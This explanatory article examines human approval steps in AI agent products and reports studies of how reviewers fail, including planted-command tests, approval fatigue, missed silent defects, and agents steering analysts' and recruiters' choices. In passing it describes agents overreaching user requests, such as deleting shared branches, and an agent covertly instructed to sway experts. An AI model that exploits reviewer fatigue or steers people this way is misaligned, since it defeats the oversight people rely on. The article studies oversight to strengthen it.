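# Human approval steps in AI products: what they catch and who should be allowed to approve what

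## What a human review step in an AI product is

A human review step is a point at which a person looks at what an AI product proposes to do, or has already done, and accepts or refuses it. These steps matter most in products that run an agent, an AI system that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, sending messages or making payments. An agent's mistaken payment can go through before anyone notices the error, while a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody relies on it. In an international consensus report on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) identify the ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models, and they include human oversight among ten principles for managing the risk.

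In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. All 21 relied on their users in some way to keep the agent within bounds, and 15 could pause a running agent to ask for approval. The reviewer, who answers these requests, is often the person who started the agent.

### How an agent works and where it can stop

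These agents run a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop as planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome, repeated until the task ends. The model itself only produces output. When the plan calls for an action, the model writes a tool call, which consists of the name of a function and the values to run it with. Surrounding software, called the harness, runs the function and feeds the result back to the model as new input.

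For example, a company's accounts department might use an agent to process supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the model writes a call to a tool that reads the document, and the harness runs the tool and returns the supplier's name and the amount. The model then looks up the purchase order in the same way, and the process continues until the agent has paid the invoice or set it aside.

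Mistakes do more harm at some steps of this work than at others. Matching an invoice to an order changes only the company's own books, and a clerk can undo a bad match at any time before payment. Changing a supplier's bank details sends every later payment to the new account, even though the agent overwrites only one field and no money moves at the time. Paying sends money out of the company, which may not get it back.

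Many approval steps come after the model writes a tool call and before the harness runs it, when the call has had no effect and the software has an exact description of it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes the sequence for developers who use its agent toolkit. Instead of executing the tool, the run records an interruption and gives the developer's application a saved state. The application approves or rejects the pending call, and the same run resumes from that state. Because the state can be stored, the reviewer doesn't have to respond immediately. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company, describes approvals that can wait for months without keeping the agent running.

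### Four forms of review

An approval prompt is an on-screen request for a person to allow or refuse one action before it happens. In Manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. For the invoice agent, the prompt would be a box showing a supplier's name, a new account number and two buttons. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found frequent approval prompts in four. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode requested approval for every action covered by a permission policy, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

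Many products let a reviewer answer once for a whole class of later actions. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* explains that the reviewer then exercises judgement when granting the permission rather than before each action, and it advises against any grant that covers a type of operation without limits on its details. An automated check, which is a rule or a second model that allows or blocks an action without asking a person, can also replace the reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began using such a check for routine decisions by default in August 2026. Later versions extended that default to interactive terminal sessions on every plan, though organisations that apply Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, still start in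 Manual mode. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Plan approval comes earlier, when a person accepts an agent's proposed course of action before the agent starts on it. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit anything until the user accepts. The user can normally accept and continue in auto mode, accept and review each edit, or keep planning. Choosing the first option also gives up most of the later prompts. The documentation notes that Shift+Tab, which normally leaves plan mode, approves the plan when the approval question is open. The invoice agent might propose on Monday to match 240 invoices, update two suppliers' bank details and pay everything due by Friday. If the agent has not yet read the new account numbers, a reviewer can judge whether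 the plan is a sensible week's work but not whether those numbers are genuine.

With sign-off, the person accepts finished AI work, such as a report, a code change or a recommended decision. Programmers do this through pull requests, bundles of changes that wait for approval before they join the main code. Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting service GitHub, can write pull requests itself. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* warns the user who receives Copilot's work that their own approval will not count and that another reviewer must approve. This rule is meant to ensure an independent review, according to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*. Here too the reviewer may now be software, because administrators can let Copilot's own review count as a required approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot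 code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). This setting is off by default. The invoice company would use sign-off for a batch of payments that the agent has prepared but not sent.

When inspection happens afterwards, the agent acts and a person reviews the results later. Claude Code also has a mode for this, in which the agent edits files freely and the programmer reads the changes when convenient. This is reasonable for work that someone can reverse, such as invoice matching, but inspecting payments after they are made can only find mistakes, not prevent them.

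### Confirming an action or taking it over

Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's cloud service for building agents, has two kinds of pause that look alike to the user. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates both with an assistant that books employees' time off.

In the simpler design, user confirmation, the developer marks which functions need the user's approval. The agent can look up an employee's remaining leave without approval, but when it proposes to book leave, the application shows the employee the proposed values with Confirm and Reject buttons. The agent makes the booking if the employee confirms. With return of control, the agent passes the function and its values to the application instead of executing the call itself. The application shows the values in an editable form, so the employee can correct a mistake, such as leave that starts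 on a Sunday, before submitting it. The application then makes the booking.

If reviewers can edit a request instead of only answering yes or no, their changes need to be checked too. In AWS's example, the agent checks a request for three days of leave against a balance of five, then hands it to the employee. If the employee changes the three to 100, the agent's check no longer applies, and the system that books the leave has to check the balance again. Similarly, if a clerk could correct an amount on the invoice agent's payment form, the new amount would have to be checked against the purchase order.

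Amazon has since renamed the service Agents Classic and closed it to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing agents keep working. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode* directs developers to its successor, AgentCore, which keeps the idea of return of control. The developer defines a tool, and when the model calls it, the harness pauses and passes the call to the developer's code, which handles the exchange with the person and sends the answer back.

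AWS says both of the original designs work best when the application's user is also the approver. For separate reviewers, it suggests Step Functions, a service that runs a process as a series of steps. The process issues a token and pauses until an approval application returns the token with a yes or a no. The invoice company would need something like this for bank details if it does not want the clerk who runs the agent to approve their own request.

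### Four jobs for one click

Cloudflare gives four reasons to pause for human approval: regulations may require it, high-stakes operations need oversight, people catch errors that AI misses, and users feel more confident when they can approve critical actions. The last reason concerns only users' feelings, and none of the four covers who is accountable for the decision. To judge a review step, it is more useful to ask which of four purposes the approval is meant to serve: detecting errors, granting permission, assigning responsibility or satisfying a rule.

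These jobs have different requirements. To detect an error, the reviewer needs the facts that would reveal it and enough knowledge to interpret them. To grant permission, the reviewer needs the authority to approve that kind of action, and someone with that authority can permit a payment without examining it. To assign responsibility, there must be a reliable link between a particular person and a particular decision. To satisfy a rule, the reviewer may need to be qualified or may only need to be a second person, depending on the rule.

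Suppose a fraudulent email that appears to come from a supplier asks for payment into a new account. The agent drafts the change to the supplier's bank details, and the clerk who started the run clicks Approve. The software treats the click as permission and overwrites the old account number. If the screen showed only the new number, the review caught nothing, because a number alone doesn't show who owns the account. The log now records that the clerk approved the change, so the company can hold the clerk responsible, even though the clerk arguably had no means of spotting the fraud. And if company policy requires a second person to approve changes to bank details, the clerk's approval broke that policy while appearing to comply with it.

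The payment two days later is even harder to judge, because the amount and the supplier's name are both correct. A finance director with full authority could follow every policy in approving it and still send the money to a thief. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approvals for agents, observes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action, and identifies this as a problem that agents add to older permission screens.

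Amazon's time-off assistant has a milder version of the same mismatch. By choosing Confirm, an employee shows that they meant to request those days off. The employer must still approve the request separately, and someone else normally does that.

### What the software can record

An interface can record which account clicked, when, and on what text. AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the notification and the response, the operation, the decision, and any escalation. Escalation means passing an action to a person, or to a more senior person, for a decision.

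Developers have to build the record of who approved an action themselves. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* describes a field that returns the answer, confirm or deny, to the agent, but no field for who gave it. With Step Functions, the approval application holds the credentials and reports the decision on the reviewer's behalf, so AWS tells developers to add the reviewer's identity from the application's own logs. Cloudflare's sample code for expense approvals creates a table with columns for the decision, who made it, when and why, but the sample Approve button passes the name "admin" no matter who presses it. OpenAI's sample prints a message that approval is required and then approves the call on the next line, with no person involved, though OpenAI's text does allow for "a person or policy" to decide. These are teaching examples, and a developer should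 replace such parts before launch, because a product that kept them would still register approvals even when the recorded name was wrong or no person had reviewed the action.

The recorded text can also mislead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, describes a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

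The ability to click "approve" comes with an account, but the authority to approve comes from an organisation or from law. An account name does not show whether its owner can recognise a forged supplier letter, has a private interest in the payment, or may approve a sum that large. Someone has to supply the software with those facts. Without them, software can do little more than Cloudflare's code for actions that need several approvers, which refuses a second approval from the same user ID but cannot detect that the second approver works for the first.

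### Automation bias and approval fatigue

A log of clicks also doesn't show whether the reviewer checked anything, and research on automation gave reasons to doubt that reviewers do so decades before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied the job of operators who monitor automated industrial plants. Drawing on earlier experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Requiring operators to keep a written log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even a tireless operator would face another difficulty, because the plant's owner installed the automatic system to do the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well.

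Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) treated overreliance on automation as a form of misuse that can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments on the subject in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many similar approval prompts. The term comes from computer security, and researchers now apply it to AI agents. People who oversee agents also face the older problem of keeping watch, which Bainbridge described.

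Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. A long run of approvals is therefore weak evidence that they had come to trust the agent. Bias, unlike this gradual loss of care, can affect even the first approval. A clerk may accept the first bank change of the morning because the agent has labelled it "verified", and by the fortieth prompt may have stopped reading the label.

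## What reviewers catch when they approve single actions

A catch rate is the share of harmful or wrong items that a reviewer or an automated check stops. Measuring it requires knowing which items were bad, and an approval log doesn't show this because it records missed errors and correct approvals the same way. Researchers therefore plant bad items themselves. Anthropic did this at large scale before it made auto mode, Claude Code's automated check, the default in August 2026.

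### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

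The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error for the human figure is only about two percentage points either way, so any serious doubt about it has to be about the study's design.

People also stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session, about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start, and Anthropic does not say whether it assigned the timing at random.

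For the same reason, the study can't show whether the average comes from one tester in seven reading every prompt or from all of them reading a prompt now and then. Finding the careful people would help an employer only in the first case.

### Would people catch more in their own work?

The testers had none of their own code at risk. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* reported that how closely they watched an agent depended partly on how risky the task felt, so people may well be less careful in a test environment.

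Research on browser warnings supports this suspicion. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reviews a laboratory study in which 80% of Firefox users clicked through a warning about an insecure connection to their bank. More than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. When Akhawe and Felt measured ordinary browsing, users clicked through a similar Firefox warning 33% of the time, though its wording had changed since the laboratory study.

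The task in Anthropic's study was probably also easier than real review because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous. Real mistakes often look more reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work on a codebase. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A reviewer who skimmed that command would think it matched the request.

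A smaller experiment found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of a simulated personal assistant's 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the user's request, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. Several conditions made the task easier. More than a third of the prompts were for actions that overreached, the session took only minutes, and each prompt described the action in plain language. Participants had also just answered questions about when an assistant should ask first.

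Refusal rates varied greatly with the action. In Yan's experiment, 27 of the 34 participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only four refused an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. Most of them may have thought the call was helpful. A single "human catch rate" therefore means little without a description of the errors and how often they appear.

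The catch rate also means little without the rate at which reviewers refuse acceptable items. Someone who refused every prompt would have caught every dangerous command in Anthropic's test, but would have made the agent useless. In Yan's experiment, the 34 participants who decided on each action themselves allowed 94% of the actions the task required. Anthropic reports no such figure for its testers.

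### Adding a person to an automated check

Anthropic published enough detail to test whether a person would catch many of the dangerous commands missed by software that catches 89% of them. The software check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the check allowed. I calculated the other entries in this table by subtraction.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
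|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If an action runs only when both the check and the person allow it, together they stop 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone stops 89.0%, so the person adds about half a percentage point.

The testers caught six of the check's 116 misses, about 5%. A standard risk calculation, which assumes that people and software make mistakes independently, predicts that they would have caught 13.6%, or about 16. If the sessions were independent of one another, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred times. It probably arose because some commands look harmless to both people and software. Multiplying the two miss rates therefore underestimates the risk of a layered system. The error is small here (9.5% predicted, 10.4% observed) because the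 testers caught so little, but it could be larger with a more capable reviewer.

People and software judged the commands separately in this study, so the overlap figures don't show how closely people would look at actions that software had already checked. A person who knows that a check has passed an action might trust it and look less closely, but a person who sees only a few doubtful actions a day might look much more closely than the testers did.

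These results also come from a setting where the testers had little chance to use their main advantage, knowing what they had asked for, because the planted command was not part of anyone's real project. In earlier tests on 52 real actions that went beyond a user's instructions, Anthropic's check let through 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. An attentive user can judge that better than software can.

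The combined figure of 943 also depends on letting either the person or the check block an action. If the person can overrule the check, adding a person may reduce protection. At the extreme, if testers had decided every case and chosen as they did in the study, the 800 commands that only the check blocked would have run. A warning from the check would presumably make people more cautious, but it would not make them refuse everything. In another condition of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the actions first and passed all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

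### Flagged sessions in real use

Tests with planted commands cannot measure how much harm occurs in practice, so Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live production database.

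Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Users chose their own mode, so this does not prove that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was not yet the default, and some people may have kept manual approval for their most dangerous work. Anthropic had written that auto mode did not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. If users followed that advice, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if people were better reviewers than auto mode.

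Counting only flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 24, and the safety system flags all 24. If it flags 381 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those contain serious harm. If it flags 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because they run longer and contain more that could trigger a flag, the rate is 2.4%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's percentages, and Anthropic gives no session counts that would rule out this explanation. A stronger test would assign the modes at random and count harm across all sessions.

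The comparison shows that serious, unrequested harm occurs in sessions with manual approval. It can't show how often a person saw the harmful action before it ran, because a user's standing rules may let some actions through without an approval prompt.

### What an approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click reflexively, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the approval rate is weak evidence of reflexive clicking, because careful reviewers would also approve most prompts. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%, both above the observed 97%. At 97%, users would refuse 30 requests in a thousand, at least 29 of them harmless, and the rate wouldn't show whether they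 had refused the harmful one.

Automated review is a useful comparison because boredom can't explain its approvals. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a model that reviews requests from OpenAI's programming agent. It approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the agent's restricted workspace, and it denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. A reviewer can therefore approve nearly everything in ordinary use and still catch most of the bad cases. This makes the 13.6% catch rate much better evidence of poor human review than the 97% approval rate.

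The approval rate also leaves out actions that never trigger a prompt. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users give the agent even more freedom. As users exempt routine actions, the mix of remaining prompts changes, so the approval rate can change even if reviewers read just as carefully as before.

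Users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that they don't simply accept whatever the agent offers. But people may reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as preferring a different design, wanting a smaller change or having forgotten to mention something. They also see a plan before any work has started, when it is natural to discuss it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts work in progress. Anthropic planted no harmful plans, so there is no catch rate to compare with the 13.6%. A manager reviewing the invoice agent's plans might reject two in five because the payment dates were inconvenient and never notice a fraudulent supplier.

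### Earlier prompts and security warnings

An earlier Anthropic article put the approval rate for Claude Code's prompts at 93%. The agent, its users and their exemptions could all have changed between that count and the later one of 97%, so the rise may not mean that users became less careful.

Microsoft had seen similar numbers with Windows Vista, which asked for approval before programs made changes to the whole computer. Fathi, then a Microsoft vice president, reported in *User Account Control* that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after Vista's first major update. Fathi worried that people were answering out of habit. A laboratory study supported this worry better than the approval rate did. Only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they had seen a prompt, and some did not remember seeing one at all.

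People do not always click through browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt recorded 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in 2013. Users clicked through 7% of Firefox's malware warnings but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. Nearly all the malware warnings were accurate, while misconfigured websites often triggered the connection warnings. The browsers also differed in warning design and in which sites triggered warnings, which helps explain why Firefox users clicked through only 33% of insecure-connection warnings.

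Of Chrome's insecure-connection warnings, people clicked through the most common type, for an unrecognised certificate issuer, most often and fastest. They clicked through 82% of these warnings, and half of those clicks came within about 1.7 seconds. They clicked through 57% of the less common warnings about expired certificates, and half of those clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of warning fatigue.

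Experiments that follow the same people over time can test that interpretation more directly. Psychologists call the effect habituation, meaning that people respond less to something as it repeats. A research review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to two after three exposures. For *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran a three-week experiment with people who installed apps on their own mobile devices. Participants heeded the apps' permission warnings substantially less over the three weeks, though the decline was slower when the warnings' appearance varied. These findings make fatigue a more plausible explanation for the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study, although that study did not follow individuals.

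Users probably habituate more to an agent's approval prompts than to browser warnings. A browser shows a warning when it detects a possible problem, whereas Claude Code in Manual mode shows a prompt based on the type of action, and almost every such action is harmless.

### A month of the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and 10 of them are harmful. These numbers are invented, but applying the catch rates from Anthropic's study to them gives a sense of scale.

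| Who reviews all 10,000 actions | Harmful actions stopped per month | Harmful actions let through per month | Let through per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A person, at the average rate (13.6%) | 1.4 | 8.6 | 103.7 |
| A person, at the rate after 50 prompts (5%) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 114.0 |
| An automated check (89.0%) | 8.9 | 1.1 | 13.2 |
| Both, with either able to refuse (89.6%) | 9.0 | 1.0 | 12.5 |

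The second row is probably more realistic than the first for a clerk who works alone. Ten thousand actions a month is more than 450 per working day, so the clerk would pass the fiftieth prompt within about an hour.

False rejections add to the work. In Anthropic's earlier tests, its check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, which Anthropic treated as harmless. At that rate, the check would block about 40 of the company's harmless actions each month, along with the nine harmful ones. A clerk who refused 3% of actions, as Claude Code users do, would refuse 300 a month, and at the average catch rate only one or two of those would be harmful.

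Both catch rates may be overestimates for invoices. A destructive computer command can be recognisable from its text, but neither a clerk nor a check can recognise a fraudulent account number without outside information, such as confirmation from the supplier on a known phone number. The table also counts all ten harmful actions equally, although a changed account number can do far more damage than a mismatched invoice.

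## What reviewers catch in finished work and recommendations

Sign-off, unlike an approval prompt, covers the result of many steps the agent has already taken, most of which the reviewer never saw. Suppose the invoice agent prepares a batch of 240 payments. The amounts depend on choices it made during the week, such as whether two similar invoices were duplicates, or which order a supplier's credit note belonged to. The manager who signs sees only a list of names and sums. To check the choices, the manager would have to find out that the agent made them and then redo some of the work.

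A recommendation may also have no right answer to check against. In its study of 1,053 testers, Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, so it could count how many people refused them. But competent people can reasonably disagree about whether to drop a supplier or hire a candidate, so a catch rate has no meaning for these decisions. Researchers instead measure how far the AI's recommendation moves the person's choice.

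### Code that passed its checks

Software usually has a right answer, so it is a good place to measure how often sign-off catches errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code. In two others its code failed the automatic checks supplied with the task. In the last two its code contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not detect. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit their work once the checks passed, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

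Participants readily noticed the visible failures, which is unsurprising because a comment beside the failed checks exposed the problem and nobody could move on until the checks passed. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%).

Participants were about as confident when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unfixed defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for fixed defects and 4.12 for missed ones. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better sign of whether they had fixed a defect, at least when compared with their own usual level. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed.

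Few participants skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks with a silent defect (of 71) |
|---|---:|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

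Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total to 28. The largest drop came between the first two rows. In 23 tasks the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for.

One of the tasks shows why generic checking fails. The code had to total each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the defective version ignored refunds. Rerunning the example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The invoice agent could make the same mistake with a supplier's credit note, and a manager reading through the batch would see a plausible amount in every row.

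Activity logs also recorded little of the careful review, so counting clicks and keystrokes would not have identified the tasks that went well. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), probably because they were reading or thinking.

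It is hard to say how well the 39% would carry over to a workplace. Four of each person's six tasks began with faulty code, which is far more than most reviewers meet and should have kept people alert. Participants also saw their results halfway through, after which the rate rose from 28% to 51%. One said that learning of a failure suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". But another said the tasks felt low-stakes and that serious work would get more checking. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% between tasks, so a different choice of six defects could have produced a very different average.

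### Judgement calls with two reasonable answers

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom*, a randomised trial of decisions in which neither answer was wrong. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome. Each used Claude Code to analyse data from an invented farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised farms' productivity, then recommend expanding or ending it.

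*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the four decisions in the analysis and the final recommendation. Analysts had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use for comparing farms, whether to assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and whether to weight farms by production or count them equally. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, leave the data unchanged, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

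The coin flip makes the result informative. If an agent recommends the option it considers best, an analyst may agree because that option is better. If the agent's preference is random, an independent analyst should match it half the time. The analysts went with the agent's option 86% of the time.

Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it. If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the coin determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. The analysts would have made the other 28 the same way whichever option the agent favoured, and about half of those matched its preference by chance.

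KIberblick reports that when the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence in what they wrote afterwards. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They weren't necessarily hiding anything, since a good argument is still a reason for a choice whoever thought of it first. But a well-argued justification attached to a sign-off is weak evidence that the person who signed it reached the conclusion independently.

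Both options were defensible at every step, so an analyst who followed the agent throughout could still have delivered competent work, perhaps better than they would have produced alone. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. An organisation that only wants a sound analysis might be happy with that. But it has a problem if it counts the analyst's signature as a second opinion, because on most of these decisions the only opinion was the agent's, which had been chosen at random.

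The agent's effect on the final recommendation was weaker and uncertain. Its preference shifted the choice between expanding and ending the programme by 17 percentage points. If the preference had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The trial had only 50 participants, too few to distinguish a modest effect from none.

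Analysts may have thought harder about the recommendation than about the steps leading to it, but those steps still mattered a great deal. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. This is probably because the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4% before it would support the programme, and the choice of measure or method could put the estimate above or below that threshold. A reviewer who concentrates on the final yes or no may be reviewing a decision that the earlier choices have already determined. Turner similarly argues that in data analysis generally, the code and calculations can all be correct while the conclusion rests on choices the author barely considered.

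The 86% figure comes from an agent told to argue for one side. Outside an experiment, an agent might present both options more evenly, and people might then follow it less. But it would probably still favour some options. KIberblick reports that when the agent was not told to take a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many organisations use the same model, they could all end up deciding the same questions in the same way, and their agreement would look like independent confirmation.

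The trial also used a single task with synthetic data, in a field new to the participants. Nearly a third had two years or less of analysis experience. Someone with ten years' experience of farming data might have had firmer views on yield per hectare, although IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence.

### Hiring and lending

Recommendations about people can be harmful even when each one is defensible on its own. Choosing either of two equally qualified applicants is reasonable, but choosing the white applicant in nine out of ten such pairs is discrimination.

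*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Washington, measured how biased advice affects people. The researchers recruited 575 people in the United States through an online research panel and obtained usable data from 528. Participants shortlisted applicants for jobs drawn from 16 occupations. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose three of five applicants. Two were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all similarly qualified. The fifth lacked the qualifications. Anyone who left out the fifth had to choose two applicants from one pair and one from the other, so unbiased participants would together favour each pair about half the time.

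Without AI advice, participants chose mostly white applicants for high-status jobs 49.3% of the time, according to Brookings' *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*. When a simulated AI recommended only the white applicants, that figure rose to 90.4%. When it recommended only the non-white applicants, participants chose mostly non-white applicants 90.7% of the time. The recommendations influenced choices about equally in both directions, so existing prejudice can't be the main explanation.

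When the simulated AI always favoured one group, participants resisted a little, and their choices differed from its recommendations by about 9 to 15 percentage points. They made no measurable correction to the milder bias that Wilson and colleagues had modelled on the preferences of real language models, which is the kind an employer is most likely to meet. For high-status jobs, the milder version favoured white applicants about 74% of the time, and participants chose mostly white applicants 75% of the time.

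Some participants who called the recommendations poor still chose very differently after seeing them, so a low opinion of the advice did not reliably prevent it from influencing people.

Participants were much better at avoiding the applicant who was plainly unqualified. Wilson and colleagues discarded every scenario in which a participant chose that applicant, which removed only 15% of scenarios. Random choice would have included the unqualified applicant 60% of the time. Participants did not have to overrule the simulated AI to avoid this applicant, because it never recommended them. They could also see the problem on the page, whereas they could not have learned from the page that the AI's advice was biased.

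Most of these participants were not recruiters, and four minutes is a short time, although earlier hiring experience made no significant difference. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran a larger experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

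The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained models on these results to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models could use an applicant's gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models did not have that information. Each professional then chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed.

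The professionals who used a generic model had more help than most reviewers get. The screen showed how much each characteristic counted towards an applicant's grade, and the researchers explicitly warned that relying on the model might lead to discrimination. They still followed the advice as often as those who used a fair model, and their oversight did not prevent the model's discrimination.

Using a fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality, and people overrode fair advice to suit such preferences. Letting reviewers overrule a model can therefore introduce a bias that the model did not have.

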